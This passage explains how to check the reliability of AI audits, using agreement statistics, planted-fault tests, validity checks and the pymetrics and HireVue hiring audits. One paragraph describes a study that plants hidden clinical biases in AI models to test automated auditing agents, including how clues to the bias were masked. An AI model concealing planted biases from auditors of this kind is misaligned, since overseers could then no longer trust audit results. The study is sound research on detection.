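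Kuehnert, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *The "Who", "What", and "How" of Responsible AI Governance*, reviewed 226 published tools for responsible AI, including checklists, documentation templates and software for measuring bias. Of these, 63.7% came with no evidence that anyone had checked whether the tool was easy to use or did what its makers intended.

The researchers counted a hypothetical case study as validation, so fewer than the remaining third of the tools have been shown to work. They also left out tools available only on special request, so the figure is a poor guide to the private methods of consultancies and accountancy firms. Some of the untested tools came from experts who had consulted widely, and Kuehnert and colleagues suggest that these experts may have seen no need for further validation. Several of the same researchers later piloted the Carnegie Mellon framework on two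 systems, which is more testing than most of these tools had.

### Repeating the calculations

If the data are available, the easiest test is for a second person to apply the auditor's method to the same records and see whether they get the same numbers. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to record their procedures, evidence, criteria and reasoning in enough detail for another auditor to do this.

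They also recommend pre-registration, in which the auditor writes down the questions, measures and success criteria before seeing any results. Without it, a repeatable result can still mislead. If an auditor tries four cut-offs on a hiring tool, gets impact ratios of 0.72, 0.75, 0.78 and 0.82, and reports only the last, anyone who repeats the reported calculation will also get 0.82 but won't see the other three results.

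Commercial auditors in New York City publish summaries with counts and rates, so readers can redo the final division and notice errors such as a ratio above 1, which the city's formula can't produce. But readers can't repeat the earlier steps, in which the auditor cleaned the employer's records and decided whom to count. Commercial risk scores and maturity ratings are even harder to check, because firms seldom publish their scoring rules.

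### When two auditors rate the same systems

Suppose two auditors each assess the same 50 systems:

| | Auditor B passes | Auditor B fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor A passes | 38 | 5 | 43 |
| Auditor A fails | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| Total | 43 | 7 | 50 |

They agree on 40 of the 50, or 80%, which sounds reassuring. But each auditor passes 86% of systems, so they would often agree even if they handed out their verdicts at random. The chance of that is 0.86² + 0.14², or about 76%. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the possible agreement beyond chance the auditors achieved:

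κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Agreement corrected for chance is (0.80 − 0.76) ÷ (1 − 0.76), or about 0.17, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. In the table, at least one auditor failed 12 systems, but both failed only two of them. A vendor that failed with auditor A would have had a 5 in 7 chance of passing with auditor B.

Kappa tends to be low when nearly every system passes, even if the auditors usually agree. If the auditors had both passed 20 systems, both failed 20 and split on the same 10, they would still agree on 80%, but kappa would be 0.6. Gwet's AC1 estimates chance agreement differently and comes to about 0.74 for the original table. A firm could truthfully report either a kappa of 0.17 or an AC1 of 0.74 for the same 50 audits. It should publish the table's four counts so that readers can choose which statistic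 to use.

Studies have found anything from close agreement to very little between people assessing AI systems. In *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), eight people from universities and industry rated security threats to a system that lets AI agents make payments. After practising on two examples, they filled in 21 separate factors for each threat. These answers determined the overall severity band, which the raters never chose directly. It matched the original rater's band in 111 of 120 ratings, or 92.5%. That figure doesn't correct for chance agreement. The narrow questions and practice probably helped the raters agree.

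In *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework*, Huang, Halak and Kang (2026) tried to make assessments more repeatable by leaving most of the scoring to software. They used formal methods to verify that the same control scores always give the same result, for every possible combination of scores. But people still score the controls, from 0 to 3, by following a rubric, and the software doesn't catch their errors.

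*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) found poor agreement among three raters who judged AI responses about mental health. Only about 27% of the variation in their ratings came from real differences between the responses, and the rest came from disagreement and measurement error. The raters disagreed most on the highest-stakes items, and they disagreed consistently because they worked from different clinical approaches. An auditor in this position should report the disagreement, because averaging the scores would hide a professional dispute that a buyer ought to know about.

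None of these studies had commercial firms repeat one another's client work. Brundage and colleagues propose that funders pay for public data on how often auditors reach the same conclusion from the same evidence, and that an oversight body have a separate auditor with equal access redo some audits. New York's Comptroller showed that a second review can matter a great deal by re-checking 32 companies that the city had already reviewed. Clients have little reason to pay for a second review. HR Brew's *What does an audit for bias in automated hiring tech really mean* (2022) reports that HireVue commissioned two outside evaluations, but one covered bias and the other validity, so neither was a check on the other.

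### Planted faults and the value of a pass

Two auditors can agree and both be wrong, so measuring how often an auditor is right requires cases where someone already knows the answer.

The following rates are assumed, to show why this matters. Suppose 20% of systems have a serious fault, and an audit catches half of those and wrongly flags 10% of the sound ones. For 1,000 systems:

| | Serious fault | Sound | Total |
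|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 100 | 720 | 820 |
| Fail | 100 | 80 | 180 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

Of the 820 systems that pass, 100 (about 12%) have a serious fault. The audit has reduced the buyer's risk from 20% to 12%, which is useful, but most people would expect a system that "passed" to be much safer than that. The risk would fall below 3% if the audit caught 90% of faults, or if the audit were no better but only 5% of systems had a serious fault to begin with. A firm whose clients rarely have problems later may therefore be good at auditing, or may have careful clients.

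A planted-fault test can measure how many faults an audit catches and how often it flags sound systems, but not how common faults are. As in the test suggested for drift monitors, the tester damages some copies of a system and gives the auditor all the copies without saying which are damaged. For an audit based on documents, the tester could remove a few impact assessments from the file or add a log of review meetings that never took place.

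Small tests measure an auditor's catch rate only roughly. If an auditor catches 10 of 20 planted faults, its true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 27% to 73%. With the other assumptions unchanged, a system that passes would then have a 7% to 17% chance of a serious fault. That range is still more useful to a buyer than no figure.

A test also has to keep auditors from finding the planted faults through incidental clues. *How to train your model organism* (2026) describes a test of automated auditors on AI models with deliberately planted clinical biases. An auditing agent examines a model until it is ready to decide or runs out of budget, then gives a verdict of biased, clean or inconclusive and describes the bias in its own words. The planted bias appears only some of the time. The researchers added random ethnicities to the ordinary questions so that a mention of a patient's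 race wouldn't give the bias away. They also matched the accuracy of the biased and ordinary answers so that the agent couldn't find the bias by looking for mistakes.

The researchers looked for a cheaper auditing agent whose scores resembled GPT-5's. This is a reasonable way to save money, but it measures agreement with GPT-5, so an agent that made the same mistakes as GPT-5 would score well on this test.

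Commercial firms could run tests like these on their own staff and software. Catch rates would be useful in marketing, but PwC and KPMG, for example, don't include any when they describe their services for drift.

### Ratings and later incidents

Buyers probably most want to know whether well-rated systems go on to cause fewer serious incidents. Neither Kim and colleagues nor Huang and colleagues promise this, and Huang and colleagues state that their scores don't predict how often incidents will happen. EY, a commercial seller, surveyed executives about business results rather than incidents.

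Testing whether an auditor's ratings predict serious incidents requires many systems, because such incidents are rare. Suppose 2% of well-rated systems and 6% of badly rated ones have a serious incident each year. A researcher would need to follow about 370 systems in each group for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and few specialist auditors have that many clients.

Comparing audit ratings with later incidents can also mislead when vendors fix the faults an audit finds. If an auditor fails a hiring tool, the vendor fixes it, and no incident follows, the bad rating looks like a mistake. To prevent this, a researcher could keep the ratings secret from vendors, but that would be hard to justify once an auditor had found a serious fault. As with maturity ratings, well-run companies may also record more of their incidents.

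Insurers may be best placed to check auditors' findings, because they see claims from many companies and have a financial reason to predict them. The AI Underwriting Company, for example, could eventually publish how often agents certified to AIUC-1 led to claims. This data would still leave out harms that cost the client nothing.

### Does the score measure what its name says?

Construct validity is the extent to which a tool measures what it claims to measure. A simple test is to change something that shouldn't affect the result. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) describes an audit of two commercial personality-prediction products, Humantic AI and Crystal, whose results were substantially unstable when details such as the résumé's file format changed. A difference between two applicants' scores could therefore have come from their file formats rather than their personalities.

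Tests that detect bias can still disagree about which models are most biased. Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking*, ran ten tests of occupational gender bias on the same ten language models. Eight of the tests detected bias, but their rankings of the models from most to least biased agreed no better than chance. Kendall's W, which runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 for complete agreement, was 0.07.

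The tests even found bias in different directions. Models mostly favoured women when they had to make a decision, such as choosing between two equally good candidates, but tended to follow the usual stereotypes when they wrote freely.

One possible explanation was that the ten models were too alike to rank, so Guey and colleagues added six weaker models. Several tests then became more consistent with themselves, and one test's consistency score rose from 0.39 to 0.71, where 1 is perfect. The tests still didn't agree with one another, so they probably measure different things that are all called gender bias.

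The study couldn't rule out weak agreement, because each test had only 12 to 40 questions and the main ranking covered nine models. The researchers also ran published research tests themselves and didn't compare commercial auditors. Even so, a buyer comparing two vendors' bias scores should find out whether both used the same test, because if they didn't, the lower score may mean very little.

Vendors may keep evidence of validity private. pymetrics, a company that used games to screen job applicants, showed its auditors a confidential presentation on whether the games worked, and the auditors urged it to publish the results. Its chief executive told HR Brew in 2022 that a validation study was under review for publication.

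HireVue's tool scored applicants on qualities such as adaptability and willingness to learn. ORCAA checked whether the tool's scores matched those that trained human reviewers or psychometric tests would have given. It reported that they did, but gave no figures. A match with human reviewers is some evidence of validity, but only if the reviewers can recognise an adaptable person from a short video.

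### A parallel from sustainability ratings

Ratings of companies' environmental, social and governance (ESG) records show how far professional raters can disagree. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared six agencies that rated many of the same companies. The average correlation between two agencies' ratings was 0.54, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

"Aggregate Confusion", a 2022 study of ESG ratings, traced 56% of the divergence between rating agencies to measurement, meaning that they assessed the same topic in different ways. Another 38% came from differences in which topics they covered, and only 6% from the weights they gave each topic. If AI ratings work similarly, a standard set of weights would help little. Agreeing on how to measure each topic would help more, for instance by settling whether "staff training" means that employees took a course or that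 they can spot a bad recommendation. The study also found that an agency's overall view of a company influenced its scores on particular topics. An AI assessor who is impressed by a client's leadership could easily score its testing too generously for the same reason.

AI assessments differ from ESG ratings in a few ways. ESG agencies rate companies largely from public information, and several agencies rate the same company, so researchers can see where they disagree. An AI assessor usually works alone on confidential files, so any disagreement with other assessors stays hidden. Some of the disagreement among ESG ratings also isn't error, since agencies may deliberately offer investors different views of what matters. An impact ratio, by contrast, has one correct value once the records, groups and cut-off are fixed. The comparison with ESG ratings therefore suits maturity ratings and broad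 risk scores better than bias calculations.

*Outsider Oversight* (2022) argues that when nobody has defined what an audit covers, a certificate risks becoming "cheap talk" that approves whatever the company already does.

### What the auditor was able to see

All five tests depend on what the auditor can access. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, compare access to a model's training data, its training procedure, its structure and the finished model. They conclude that auditors need at least black-box access, which means they can put their own inputs into the finished model and see the outputs. The same training data or code can produce many models that behave differently, so an auditor who sees only the data or code can't be sure how the model on sale behaves.

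The table adds two kinds of access that matter in commercial audits, past results and staff:

| What the auditor has | What it can establish | What stays unproved |
|---|---|---|
| Records of past results | How the tool scored the people who applied | How it would treat anyone else |
| The finished model, to query | How this model responds to inputs the auditor chooses | Why the developers built it this way, and whether they worked carefully |
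| Training data | Whether a group is missing or badly represented | How the finished model behaves |
| Training code and procedure | What the developers told the model to aim for | How the finished model behaves |
| The model's structure | What goes in, what comes out and how the parts connect | How the finished model behaves |
| Staff | How people use the tool and handle exceptions | Whether their account is accurate |

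An example from Facebook shows why an auditor might want more than one kind of access. Around 2017, its news feed gave emoji reactions five times as much weight as likes, which unintentionally promoted emotional posts. An auditor with access to the training procedure could have questioned that weight immediately, but would have needed the working system to measure its effect on what people saw.

Auditors with black-box access also need to test the right system. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors check whether the version they test and its settings match those in use.

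How much a vendor shares may depend on what the auditor presumes. If the auditor treats a tool as compliant until the evidence proves otherwise, the vendor has a reason to share very little, because a small sample rarely proves anything. Cen and Alur point out that presuming the tool is non-compliant gives the vendor a reason to share more. That presumption would be harsh on small employers, though, who may never have enough applicants to prove that their tool is fair.

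### pymetrics and HireVue

Two American hiring audits from 2020 show how much access and publication matter. Researchers at Northeastern University audited pymetrics and published the audit as a paper in 2021. ORCAA audited HireVue and wrote an eight-page report.

| | pymetrics | HireVue |
|---|---|---|
| What the auditors examined | Source code, one complete set of client data, internal documents and a live demonstration | Documents and interviews |
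| What outsiders can read | The methods and results, the contract and the budget | A summary of the concerns and planned fixes |
| Are there test results? | Yes, including ratios at different cut-offs | None by group |
| What outsiders can't check | The screening code and the data, which are confidential | The test results, and whether HireVue made the fixes |

In *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues examined whether pymetrics' software enforced the four-fifths rule before the company released a model. They didn't tell the company how they would test it. In a planted-fault test of pymetrics' safeguards, they invented data for a client's employees to try to get a biased model past the checks, but couldn't.

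The auditors also found that nothing in the software stopped a pymetrics data scientist from skipping the bias check and uploading a model. The company relied on a checklist of more than 100 questions and a review by a second data scientist, which the auditors considered reasonable protection.

Some players hadn't finished all the games, which left gaps in the data that were more common in some groups than others. pymetrics filled the gaps with the median value. Wilson and colleagues retested the model with the gaps filled in other ways, and it still met the four-fifths rule for cut-offs up to the 80th percentile. This result doesn't cover an employer that interviews only the top 10% of applicants, because its cut-off is the 90th percentile.

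The audit of pymetrics had limits. The company chose most of the code samples, and four of the paper's eight authors worked there, although the auditors say that these four neither wrote nor changed the audit's methods or results. The company paid for the audit in full, through a grant to the university, before it saw the findings. By agreement, the auditors didn't question the four-fifths rule or test combinations of race and sex. They also didn't examine whether the games measure anything relevant to a job, so a fair test that measured nothing relevant could have passed.

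ORCAA reported that HireVue's assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". Its report describes the company's rules for bias testing in detail. For example, HireVue treated an impact ratio above 0.8, with at least 50 people in each group and 400 overall, as showing no evidence of a practically significant gap. But the report doesn't give any of the ratios, so readers can judge whether the rule is sensible but not whether any tool met it.

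The auditor also found that HireVue's software set aside about 5% of videos for a person to score, and that the rate differed by ethnicity, mainly because minority applicants more often gave very short answers. HireVue began scoring those answers automatically, which closed the gap in how often videos went to a person. The report has no figures that an outsider could use to check whether the automatic scores were fair.

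HireVue also made the audit sound broader than it was. It told The Markup that it had worked with ORCAA to choose a "representative use case" (*Can auditing eliminate bias from algorithms*, 2021). But ORCAA wrote in its report that the case was "not necessarily common or representative" of HireVue's business, because ORCAA had encouraged the company to choose a challenging one. Readers had to sign a legal agreement before they could see the report and compare the two statements, according to VentureBeat's *What algorithm auditing startups need to succeed*.

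HireVue's chief data scientist called the two audits "very different", and they differ greatly in how well anyone else can check them. A second team with the same access could repeat most of the tests on pymetrics and see whether the results held. To check the HireVue audit, a second team would first have to ask the company for the results. This doesn't show that ORCAA did worse work, since its interviews raised concerns that a review of code would probably have missed.
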